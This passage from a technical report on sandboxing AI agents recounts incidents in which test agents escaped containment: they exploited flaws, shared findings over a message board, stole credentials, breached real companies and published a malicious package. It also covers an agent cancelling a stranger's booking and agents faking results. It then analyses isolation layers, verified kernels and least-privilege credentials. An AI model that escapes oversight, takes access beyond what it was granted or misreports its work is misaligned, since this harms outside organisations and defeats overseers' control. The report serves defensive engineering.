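| An attack cannot continue after an alert unless staff misjudge it | Staff let the run continue on 27 June | Human judgement |

OpenAI's accounts describe at least four previously unknown flaws in the package service and two at Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand, but the result depended on how well the testers could search for flaws. Each repair removed one flaw, but others remained, so q in the formula for repeated attempts (the chance that an exploitable flaw exists) stayed high. Agents got past the rebuilt service within about a day of the tests resuming.

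The message board resulted from a design fault. The agents didn't need to exploit a software flaw to create the first version, because OpenAI had given them a shared service where they could leave files and a credential to use it. After the rebuild, they found a way to leave messages using only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the service is not designed to keep its users' activity separate. The board made one agent's discovery available to hundreds of others, including agents that could not have made it themselves.

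The failures on 19 July required less original research from the agents. They took control of a host machine through a recent flaw that was already public. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package service without patching this flaw, which he describes as weeks old. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a conference talk in which OpenAI's staff said that the agents also exploited internal accounts with too many permissions. On the same day, agents based on another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the service anyone could read. They used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials, so revoking the old ones would not have kept them out.

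Missed warnings are harder to classify, because they had little to do with the agents' greater skill. On 27 June, the responders understood that agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other systems, but they misjudged how serious this was. If they had stopped the run and closed the route then, they would have acted two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. By July the problem was harder to undo, because OpenAI had trained the main model involved while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

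Even when the staff did act, the agents moved faster. On 19 July the first alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and gained control of the host machine. A response time that is reasonable against a human intruder can therefore be too slow against agents that share their results.

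OpenAI also had monitors that read models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting, but it did not run them on these tests. It claims that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour with hindsight during its investigation, so the claim is weak evidence about how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar incident.

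### Open internet access in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, explains that the test prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but that it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

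In the test that caused the most serious harm, the fictional target's name matched a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour before the registry's security systems automatically removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get into more of its systems. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

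These tests relied on the agents having no path to the internet, but one had been open from the start, so the agents needed no skill to get out. Once outside, they used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the mistake. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed it, and the two victims that Anthropic had been able to contact had not detected the attacks either.

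The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and the internal model stopped. The internal model had already broken into a company by then, so stopping did little to protect that company. Anthropic suggests that newer models may behave better, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases.

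Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That figure doesn't measure how often a barrier fails, because in most of the runs the agent may have had no open path, or no reason to look for one.

Company disclosures and outside investigations have brought other incidents to light. Green mentions that Google got its Gemini model to do minor damage to websites. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. These incidents vary widely in seriousness, and counting known incidents gives little indication of how many tests went as planned.

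In September, OpenAI announced that it was pausing further reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for its latest internal model. An agent had contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The company had already begun to tighten its network controls in response to the July incident. Engineers have long known that DNS can carry data out of a restricted network.

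### Bad engineering or a new level of skill

Many of these failures look like poor engineering that existing methods can fix. OpenAI gave untrusted agents a shared service with internet access, and on 19 July one of its hosts still had a publicly known flaw. Its staff also let a run continue after they had traced an attack to it. Anthropic's tests had an open internet connection. Dubach sums up the problem with the package service: "An allowed dependency became an Internet path." On this reading, a security engineer from ten years ago could have pointed out most of the mistakes, and a company that corrects them can keep testing stronger models.

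The first evidence of a new level of skill is that agents found several unknown flaws in third-party software within weeks. They then combined these flaws with stolen credentials and shared the results. Cotra called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of unintended agent behaviour (Defense One, 2026). In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI itself concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

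The Hugging Face breach best supports this view, because the company had neither invited the agents in nor built their sandbox. It was an ordinary target with a security team, and the agents still gained administrator-level access over a weekend. But engineering choices mattered there too, because the servers that processed files from outsiders also held credentials for other systems, and one of those credentials gave the agents much wider access.

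The developers have reasons to prefer one reading over the other. If the agents were extraordinarily skilled, OpenAI looks less careless and its models look more impressive. Anthropic stresses that its models got out through an open path, while OpenAI's had to exploit an unknown flaw. This makes Anthropic's models look better behaved, but it requires Anthropic to admit a more basic mistake.

Each of these incidents involved at least one mistake that established practice would have prevented, so they aren't evidence that sound engineering fails against current models, but they show that mistakes have become more dangerous. An open route or an excessive permission might once have gone unnoticed for years. Now hundreds of agents may look for it at once, and all of them can use what one finds.

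The readings therefore differ partly over how few mistakes an organisation can realistically make. After July, OpenAI knew about the danger, had strong reasons to fix it and employed capable engineers, yet an agent escaped by another route in September. That route, DNS, was old and familiar, which supports the view that poor engineering was to blame. But if even a company in OpenAI's position overlooked it, few organisations may be able to meet the standard of "sound engineering" across a large and changing network.

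Controlled tests could settle more of the dispute. One test would put models from an earlier generation into a copy of OpenAI's July environment. If they also escaped, the environment was weak even by the standards of its time. The incident allows only a comparison that is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol did less than the internal model that led the attack, although the two were of similar scale. But the internal model was specially trained in persistence and collaboration, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol could read its discoveries on the message board.

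An even more useful test would be to run the July model in a sandbox without the known mistakes. The sandbox would have no live route out, no service shared between agents, and up-to-date software, and someone would watch the runs, ready to stop them. An escape through a new flaw in a small, well-tested isolation layer would be strong evidence that ordinary engineering is no longer enough. If the model stayed inside, the sandbox would have passed for that generation, and the testers would need to run the next generation in the same sandbox, unchanged.

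The results published so far are mixed. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, though the router error weakens that result. The model failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets.

Developers could also publish how long each repair lasts before agents find another way through. The rebuilt package service lasted about a day. If that interval grew after each round of repairs to the same software, it would suggest that the models searching for flaws were running out of ones they could find. If it stayed at a day, removing the service would be better than repairing it again.

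## Isolating the place where an agent runs

Anyone who builds a sandbox has to decide which software will enforce it. Like Anderson's reference monitor, that software should be small.

Programs normally open files, use the network and start other programs by sending requests, called system calls, to the kernel. Some sandboxes let the machine's own kernel handle the agent's system calls but add rules about which ones to refuse. Others put another layer between the agent and that kernel, most often a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A hypervisor is the program that runs the virtual machines and keeps them apart, with help from the processor.

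| Where the agent's commands run | What enforces the boundary | What must be free of exploitable flaws | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The machine's kernel, through rules for each program | The whole kernel and the rules | Little speed, but some tools fail under the rules |
| Container | The same kernel, which gives a group of programs its own view of files and network | The whole kernel and the container software | Somebody must rebuild the working environment inside |
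| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | An ordinary program that handles system calls in the kernel's place | That program, or else the part of the real kernel it still uses | Slower file and network access, and some software won't run |
| Small virtual machine | The processor and a hypervisor with few simulated devices | The hypervisor, its devices and the processor | Memory and start-up time for a second kernel, and fewer features |
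| Full virtual machine | The processor and a hypervisor with many simulated devices | The same, plus every extra device | More memory and a slower start |
| Separate machine | Physical separation | Whatever still connects the machines | Hardware, upkeep and copying of files |
| No network | The absence of a connection | Nothing, if the connection is really absent | No downloads or online services |

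The first five options depend on the enforcing software having no flaw the agent can exploit, so choosing among them mainly changes q, the chance that such a flaw exists. Using a separate machine and cutting network access remove paths the agent could use, so its skill matters less. An engineer can also cut network access in any of the other options.

### Sharing a kernel with the agent

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs commands in an operating-system sandbox. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that many developers have customized their laptops for their work, and that reproducing that environment in a container takes effort. By default, Codex's commands can write inside the project, can read most of the user's files and have no network access. Stricter limits on reading would break compilers and other tools that need files from elsewhere on the machine, but without those limits,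 files containing keys may remain readable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex app lands on Windows after topping a million Mac downloads* reports that the Windows sandbox uses restricted access tokens, file permissions and separate user accounts.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends rules in the operating system because the agent's own software can check only the commands it starts. If one of those commands starts a second program, the agent's software has no control over what that program does. Operating system rules cover every program in the sandbox, however it started.

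OpenAI acknowledges that an agent can alter a development tool stored inside the project, and that if the user's editor later runs that tool, it runs outside the sandbox. No improvement to the kernel would close this gap. The full claim is therefore that the agent cannot affect the rest of the machine unless the kernel has a flaw or a trusted program runs something the agent wrote. The same gap exists in a virtual machine that shares a folder with its host. NVIDIA advises companies to block the agent from changing any configuration file that other software uses, even when the user would approve the change.

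A container makes the environment easier to reproduce and delete, but its programs still use the host's kernel, which all containers on the machine share. The Linux kernel is far larger than the supervisor program that Anderson thought nobody could verify. In tests, current models have escaped from containers with known weaknesses. Green points out that the flaw OpenAI had left unpatched in July was in the Linux kernel.

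gVisor adds a second layer. It handles most system calls itself and passes a limited set of requests to the real kernel, so an agent that takes over gVisor still has to get past the kernel's restrictions. If the two layers have independent chances q₁ and q₂ of an exploitable flaw, the chance that both do is q₁ × q₂. With 10% for each (invented figures), that is 1%. But some flaws, such as one in the processor, could defeat both layers at once. If c is the chance of a flaw of that kind, the combined chance is

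q = c + (1 − c)q₁q₂

and a c of only 2% raises the result from 1% to about 3%. Further software layers can't bring q below c, so beyond some point an engineer gains more by reducing what the layers share.

### Small virtual machines and full ones

An agent in a virtual machine has its own kernel. Even if it takes complete control of that kernel, it still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host, which is why NVIDIA recommends virtualisation in addition to its basic rules.

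In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor but could not exploit it. By late August an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits had set OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber against an ordinary virtual machine, and the model escaped. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) relays the engineer's warning that off-the-shelf virtual machines no longer contain capable agents: "There is simply too much attack surface." Even a simulated display adds code that the agent can attack.

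The engineer also tried Firecracker, a hypervisor built for security with few simulated devices. In a passage that a reader quotes under Schneier's post, he reports that the agent could freeze the machine but not escape, though it might have escaped with more time. He considers Firecracker a much harder target. The result comes from one engineer and one model, and it may reflect a low f (flaws that are hard to find) rather than a low q. Still, it is a reason to choose the small virtual machine over the full one when the agent doesn't need the extra devices. Leaving out the code for those devices also removes any flaws in it that a more skilled model could find.

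He recommends limiting how long an agent can run and giving it a fresh environment for each use. The time limit becomes less effective as models get faster, because a faster model gets more done before the limit expires. Deleting the environment after each use removes any files and footholds the previous agent left, so even a more capable agent can't use them.

### A separate machine and a missing connection

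An agent on a separate computer shares no kernel, hypervisor or processor with the company's other work. *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, advice from the consultancy Thoughtworks on a popular open-source assistant, recommends a dedicated cloud virtual machine, a separate machine or at least a separate user account. It also recommends treating the host as disposable and assuming that someone will compromise it. Both are easy to do when the computer holds one project and no credentials.

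A separate machine with an open network connection may protect very little. An agent on it can still use any service that accepts its requests, and the administrators' remote-control tools are another connection. Thoughtworks says a sandbox only marks the line between what the owner will let an agent access and what the owner can tolerate losing.

If an engineer also removes network access, the agent can't download a missing library mid-task. For the software company's repair, somebody could load the approved libraries in advance and collect the finished change afterwards. That suits work with predictable needs, but an agent without network access can't do research that depends on live web pages.

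Buyers who compare sandbox products can easily confuse a sandbox that has no path to a resource with one that relies on strong software to block the path. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, describes a public scheme that scores sandboxes from 0 to 4. A 3 means that the kernel enforces a restriction nobody can undo once it applies. A 4 means that the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox, as with a small virtual machine or a sandbox with no network device. These two examples shouldn't count as equally lasting, because only the virtual machine depends on a hypervisor without exploitable flaws. The scheme covers 26 products, but its makers inferred most of the scores from documentation. They also supply a program that checks the claims in an actual sandbox, which is better evidence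 than the score.

### Three products at Anthropic

Anthropic described in May 2026 how it chose among these options. In claude.ai, its chat service, the agent's code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files disappear after the session. This keeps the agent away from the user's computer but also prevents it from working on the files there.

Claude Code has to work on the developer's own machine. At launch it asked for approval before writing files, running commands or using the network, and users soon stopped reading the requests carefully. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox, which cut approval requests by 84%.

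Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic does not expect them to judge whether a shell command is safe. Cowork therefore shipped with a full virtual machine that runs on the user's computer. Inside it, the agent can access only the folder the user selected and a folder of Claude's settings. Credentials stay in the host's credential store. Administrators can limit which folders users may share, make a folder read-only, or forbid deletion.

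An agent may gain full rights inside that virtual machine, which would give it control of the machine's kernel. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork. The kernel enforces four of them, so an agent that controlled it could disable them. The other two operate outside the kernel and would still work. Anthropic keeps the four inner mechanisms minimal because the outer two provide most of the protection. Other companies can count the restrictions in their own sandboxes the same way, leaving out any that depend on a kernel the agent might take over.

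After data left Cowork through an address on its allowlist, Anthropic put a new filter inside the virtual machine, because only there is it possible to identify which requests belong to that machine's session. An agent with full rights inside the virtual machine might be able to disable the filter, so it shouldn't count as a surviving barrier.

Anthropic at first ran all of Cowork inside the virtual machine, including the agent loop, the program that calls the model and passes its commands on for execution. This had a security advantage over Claude Code, which has a process outside its sandbox that can allow a command to run without restrictions. A tired user or an injected prompt may cause that process to do so. Cowork had no such process, so nothing was authorized to exempt a command from the restrictions.

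But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether. Anthropic moved the loop outside the virtual machine and left code execution inside, so that Claude could still answer the user and help find the fault. The company judges the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections executed code can reach. That is right for the code, but the loop is now part of the trusted computing base. If a malicious file could take over the loop, the virtual machine would not contain the attack. Pirch and colleagues found a similar weakness in open-source assistants.

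Anthropic also moved local connectors, the programs that link Claude to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine. Some needed databases on the host, and updates to the virtual machine broke others. Each connector is now another program on the host that handles requests from the agent, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

Other developers have also put the loop outside. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents separates the loop from code execution to keep credentials away from code the model writes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026). *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run every command from Claude Code, Codex or the agent Pi in a separate Linux environment. One uses WebAssembly, a format for running code in a confined space, another uses Apple's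 containers, and the third uses a virtual machine. All three accept commands in the same form, so a company could replace a boundary that has become too weak and keep its agent.

### Established components and custom ones

Anthropic's own proxy failed while hypervisors, gVisor and a Linux system-call filter held. The company attributes this to attackers having tested the established components for much longer. The proxy checked where data was going and let it pass, as designed, but its designers had overlooked that an attacker could own an account at the approved destination. Anthropic describes a similar problem in shared folders, where a shortcut inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so software has to follow the shortcut before it checks the location. A better hypervisor would not prevent such mistakes, because they come from connecting sound components wrongly.

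The Trail of Bits result doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's record, which runs only to May 2026. The absence of a known escape also doesn't rule out a flaw. Cowork uses the hypervisors that Apple and Microsoft supply with their operating systems, while commenters on Schneier's post link some of the flaws in the Trail of Bits test to QEMU, an open-source emulator. Long use is still a reason to prefer a component, but a weaker one since Mythos Preview's findings.

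Designers should ask whether attackers have tested a component in its intended role, because wide use alone is not enough. OpenAI's package service was also an established commercial product, but its main job was to distribute software, and OpenAI had made it the agents' only way out. Firecracker was built to separate hostile programs, and many competitors are trying to break it. A package server used as a border has not been tested in this way.

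### Fewer features and safer languages

The easiest way to lower q is to remove code. According to a comment under Schneier's post, QEMU maintainer Paolo Bonzini said that one flaw was in a feature needed only for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, and that the project should retire that feature. No coding agent needs it. A company can switch off simulated displays, sound and old hardware, then run its normal tasks to see whether anything breaks.

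Programmers can also write the enforcing software in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which prevents common errors like writing past the end of a block of memory. These errors have caused many serious flaws in operating systems. But q stays above zero because memory safety does not prevent errors of logic, such as Anthropic's allowlist mistake and the flaw that Bonzini described.

### What the seL4 proof covers

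In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical description of what a program should do, called a specification, and prove that the program does it in every case the specification covers, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody tried. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, meaning a kernel that does only the most basic work and leaves functions such as device drivers to ordinary programs.

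*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems (2026)* puts the seL4 kernel at about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof, first published in 2009, shows that the C code matches its specification, which rules out crashes and undefined behaviour. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) recounts that later proofs showed the kernel also enforces access rights and stops information from flowing between separated programs. The engineers used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each logical step, so readers don't have to trust the engineers' own reasoning.

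Brendan (2026), in *Leanstral and the Economics of Proof*, puts the effort at 20 person-years and the proof at 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. At the same rate, a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years, which is why engineers prove small kernels correct but not Linux.

In the terms of the test, the claim is that programs on seL4 cannot interfere with each other unless one of the proof's assumptions is false. Those assumptions are public, which makes them easier to check than the unwritten assumptions of an ordinary sandbox:

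- **Hardware and start-up.** The original paper, *seL4*, takes the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code to be correct. On some processors, a later tool checks the compiler's output, so users there no longer need to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* warns that faults may remain in the boot code, the assembly code and the code that manages the processor's caches, which people have only reviewed by hand.
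- **Configuration.** The proof applies to particular settings. For the information-flow proof, slides by the Australian research centre NICTA (2013) list further conditions, including that devices cannot write directly to memory and that nobody changes the communication channels between separated programs.
- **Timing.** The proof does not cover what one program can learn by measuring how long operations take.

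In July 2026, *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) still listed start-up code, a simplified model of the caches and unfinished work on multicore processors among its limits. The last limit is serious because any server that runs many agents has several cores. Hardware support has improved. In the seL4 (2025) summit abstracts, Gerwin Klein reports that the share of Arm platforms with a verified version rose from 13% to 90% in a year, and that the proofs carried over to one new platform without any work by proof engineers.

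A coding agent also needs a shell, compilers and a file system, which seL4 does not provide, so a company would have to run Linux in a compartment on top of it. The proof could then help to keep the agent in its compartment, but it would not cover the Linux inside or the unverified drivers that the compartments share. In a keynote described in the seL4 (2026) summit abstracts, Anjana Rajan argues that a system can remain unpredictable even when every component behaves as proven. A verified kernel in OpenAI's sandboxes would not have closed the route through the package service, because OpenAI had permitted that connection.

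### Whether proof is becoming affordable

Language models could lower the cost of writing formal proofs. An unreliable model is less of a problem here than elsewhere because the proof checker, Isabelle, rejects a faulty proof however convincing it looks. A model can therefore make thousands of failed attempts without making the final proof less sound.

Models have improved at this work, though from a low base. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes an seL4 example in which general models failed even after several rounds of corrections from the checker. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a model trained for the task proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems, compared with 27.06% in earlier attempts. Human experts had already proved all of these theorems and written the surrounding definitions and smaller results. The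 theorems the model failed to prove may also include most of the difficult work, so a 52% success rate doesn't mean that a new kernel would take half as much work to prove.

A person also has to check the specification and read what the theorem states. If the specification omits a forbidden flow of data, Isabelle will accept a correct proof of the wrong claim. A model that writes both the specification and the proof can satisfy the checker by making the claim easier to prove.

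Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes another approach to proving isolation, in which Amazon Web Services (AWS) placed a small component beneath its hypervisor to separate customers' virtual machines. All access to a virtual machine's memory and processor state goes through this component, so the rest of the hypervisor cannot reach customers' data directly. The component became generally available in June 2026 on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor.

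Engineers wrote the Nitro Isolation Engine in a restricted form of Rust and planned for verification from the start (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and had grown to about 330,000 by the time Chong, Dockins and colleagues presented the work at a 2026 conference. The proofs cover the main operations for creating, running and removing virtual machines, but do not yet cover some device management and interrupt handling. They establish that the covered operations behave as specified and that one virtual machine cannot read or change another's private state.

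Like seL4, the AWS component depends on assumptions, including a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. AWS says it plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Until they do, customers rely largely on the company's own description.

Proof is therefore becoming affordable sooner for companies that rent a sandbox than for those that build one. A company can rent a virtual machine with a partly verified boundary and share the cost of the proof with thousands of other customers. It can't yet expect AI to verify the company's own sandbox, which changes every month and includes a large general-purpose kernel. The AWS boundary separates one rented machine from another, so if the company puts ten agents on the same machine, the proof doesn't cover their separation from each other.

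### Services where separate sandboxes meet

Agents in well-isolated sandboxes can still affect each other through anything they share. OpenAI's package service, for example, became a message board. Text left there changed what other agents did, and some agents passed text on. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green argues that these behaviors are the two components of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one victim to the next, and that email, Slack and shared documents could carry one between personal agents run by different people.

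Green's argument does not depend on a flaw in any sandbox. The relevant claim is "one agent cannot influence another unless both can reach a place where one writes and the other reads", and stronger hypervisors leave that condition untouched. Examining agents pair by pair is also hopeless. The roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's main board formed 1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2 = 719,400 pairs. An engineer can examine the shared services instead, of which there are far fewer:

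1. List every service, folder and account that more than one sandbox can reach. Take the list from the live configuration, since a diagram shows only the connections somebody remembered.
2. For each entry, find out what a sandbox can write there. File names, error messages and usage records count, as well as ordinary files.
3. Leave a harmless random marker from one sandbox and search for it from another. Finding it proves that a path exists, but failing to find it doesn't prove that there is none.
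4. Repeat the search in a sandbox started later, because two agents can also share a place at different times.

The last step is to catch state that outlives a session. OpenAI's toolkit can restore an agent's work in a new container from a saved snapshot, which is useful after a crash but may also restore whatever a compromised agent left behind. Anthropic expects a similar problem with agents' long-term memory, where a malicious instruction would be reloaded each time the agent starts.

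When a company finds a place that its agents share, the strongest remedy is to give each agent its own copy. For packages, a trusted process could fill a read-only store before the run, and the store would have no internet connection. The company pays for extra storage and has to prepare a new store when a task needs another library. Where agents must cooperate, the company can give them one channel and treat everything in it as if an outsider had written it.

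### Processors and other shared hardware

Two virtual machines that share no service may still run on the same processor. Modern processors guess what work comes next and start it early. They discard the results of wrong guesses, but traces can remain in the cache, a small fast memory, and another program may be able to infer secrets from how long its own operations take. According to *Citadel* (2023), attacks of this type, such as Spectre, can get around almost all hardware and software isolation. In the formula for layered sandboxes, they count toward c, the chance of a flaw that defeats every layer at once.

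A kernel can reduce the leak through time protection, which means clearing the traces whenever it switches programs and making every switch take the same time. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) recounts that an earlier study tested this on one x86 and two Arm platforms and found that none could clear all the relevant state, so software could not close some timing channels. Work to include time protection in seL4's proofs continues, and in September 2026 Sison still listed verifying the newest mechanisms as a next step.

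A company that runs agents can choose what shares a processor with them, even if it can't fix flaws in the processor itself. It can keep credentials and model weights off any physical machine that executes an agent's code, so that the code can't exploit such a flaw to read them. Agents that must not communicate can run on different machines. Cloud customers can't see which machine they are on, so they have to ask the provider whether other customers share it, or pay for a machine of their own.

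Giving each agent a separate physical machine is expensive, and few tasks justify it. For the software company's test repair, a small virtual machine with no credentials and no network access beyond a prepared package store would leave little for a timing channel to leak. An AI developer that tests its strongest model next to its own weights has far more to lose, and the cost of a separate machine is small compared with that potential loss.

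## Giving an agent only the permissions its task needs

A sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing access that it is supposed to have. ABC Australia reported in August 2026 that an assistant running on Claude, while booking a gym class, cancelled a stranger's reservation without its user asking it to. The assistant didn't have to escape from anything, because the booking service let any caller cancel anyone's booking. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, uses this case to distinguish isolation, which determines which resources an agent can reach, from authority, which determines what it may do with them.

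### From a task to a credential

The software company from the earlier examples can limit its coding agent's authority in five steps:

1. List the actions the task needs and the objects they apply to.
2. Give the agent its own identity for the task, with a credential that expires when the task ends.
3. Keep longer-lived secrets outside the sandbox, with an intermediary that uses them on the agent's behalf.
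4. Have fixed code compare every request with the list.
5. When the agent hands work to another agent, pass on only the authority that this part of the work needs.

The permissions an agent needs depend on how it plans to do the task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a report that an agent could prepare locally from approved records, or by fetching a larger dataset and sending it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, even though the agent could do the task without the extra ones. The agent should first look for an adequate plan that uses only the permissions it already has, and ask for more only if there is none.

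A separate identity lets the company cut off the agent without locking out the developer. Claude Cowork gives each session a token with reduced permissions, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own access. Anthropic has not settled whether agents should in general have their own identity or inherit their user's permissions, and suspects the answer is a blend. For a single task, a company can combine the two by granting the agent only the permissions that the user has and the task needs.

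CoSAI recommends generating a new credential for each task and revoking it automatically when the task ends. It notes that long-lived secrets made the Hugging Face break-in worse. Expiry is a hard barrier after the task ends, provided the service enforces it, but during the task it only adds friction, like the time limit on a sandbox.

The intermediary receives a request such as "propose this change to the repository", checks it, adds the real key and returns the result, so the agent never holds the key. The intermediary should run on another machine, because CoSAI reports that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview searched for credentials and recovered some from the memory of running programs.

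Fixed code has to decide what an agent may do, because a model can be persuaded to ignore a rule. The assistants that Pirch and colleagues studied keep some of their security guidance in text files that the model reads as instructions, and later text can override them.

Even fixed code can enforce the wrong limit. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that says only "may send mail". The credential is genuine, so the mail service would deliver any message to anyone. An engineer can check whether limits have been lost in this way by making a request just outside each one, such as a message to Bob, and confirming that the service refuses it.

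Some tokens let their holder add restrictions but never remove them, so authority can't grow as one agent passes work to the next. These tokens can't enforce limits on quantity by themselves. If an agent may buy one item and gives two other agents permission to buy one each, together they can buy two. To prevent this, the company needs a shared record in which an agent reserves the item before buying it, and checking the limit and making the reservation must happen as one indivisible step. An agent that retries after a timeout can also exceed the limit, since the original purchase may have gone through.

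### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of somebody who has less. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company assistant that runs with company-wide credentials. When an employee asks the assistant for the contents of a repository the employee can't open, the repository's access check passes because it examines only the assistant's credential. An outsider can exploit the same weakness through prompt injection.

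Agents usually have more permissions than they need because of ambient authority, meaning permissions that a program has because of where it runs. A shell command inherits whatever keys are in its environment, no matter who suggested the command. Goel ran a GPT-5.1 agent through four scenarios, ten times each without defences. When its environment contained secrets, the agent accessed them in all ten runs. In another scenario, it used the shell in 40% of runs, although tools for reading and writing files would have been enough. Goel built the scenarios to bring out these risks, so the rates are weak evidence of how often they occur in ordinary work.

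### How far one repository permission reaches

An agent's effective authority is everything it can bring about, including through other systems that act on its output. This can be much broader than its list of permissions.

Suppose the company's agent is allowed to edit only one repository. A build system, which turns source code into a working program, runs whatever is merged there and holds a credential for deploying to the cloud. Goel calls such build systems a mechanism of "privilege amplification" because they run with broader rights than the agent that triggers them.

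An engineer can compute the agent's reach by drawing a graph. Each system is a point, and an arrow runs from X to Y if X can change what Y does or can obtain a credential for Y. The calculation starts with the agent alone and adds every system that an arrow leads to, until a round adds nothing:

| Round | System added | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repository | The agent's token lets it edit and merge code |
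| 2 | Build system | It runs whatever is merged |
| 3 | Cloud | The build system holds a deployment credential |
| 4 | None | No further arrows in this example |

That one permission therefore reaches three systems. The engineer should also look for information that flows back to the agent. A failed build may print a key in its log, and a coding agent reads logs to find out why a test failed. A new key adds arrows, so the engineer has to run the calculation again.

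Preventing an agent from merging its own changes may not cut off its access to the cloud, because many build systems test proposed changes before anyone merges them. If those tests run where the deployment credential is kept, the agent can still reach the cloud by proposing a change.

The company could forbid merging and abandon automatic tests, but that would take a lot of work. It could instead forbid merging and split the build system into a test runner that handles proposals without credentials and a deployer that holds the credential and accepts only merged code. Suppose, for illustration, that the merge rule takes one day of work, the split takes three, and replacing automatic tests takes twenty. The merge rule and the split would block both routes with four days of work, compared with 21 for the merge rule and replacing the tests. In a larger graph, a standard minimum-cut algorithm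 can find the set of arrows to remove that blocks every route with the least work.

After the split, the agent should be unable to change what runs in the cloud unless a reviewer merges a harmful change or the engineer's drawing is missing an arrow for a path the agent can use. Missing arrows are likely in two places. The build instructions often sit in the repository itself, where the agent can edit them, and the test runner and deployer may share a store of partly built files. A more capable agent can't use a path that the engineer has actually removed, but it will be better at finding one that the drawing leaves out.

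Observing an agent's behaviour cannot replace this calculation, because an agent that never accessed the cloud in a month of tests may have been able to do so throughout. Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should also examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible.

### CaMeL and capability-based designs

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to use it. (This sense is unrelated to how capable a model is.) Someone who asks a deputy program to write to a file must hand over the capability for that file, so the deputy uses the requester's authority instead of its own. The idea dates from the 1960s.

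CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adapts it to agents by attaching a record to each piece of data. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, the record lists where the data came from and who may read it. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting:

1. A planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the text.
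2. An interpreter, which is fixed code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the chat, and checks the policy for sending messages before it sends anything.

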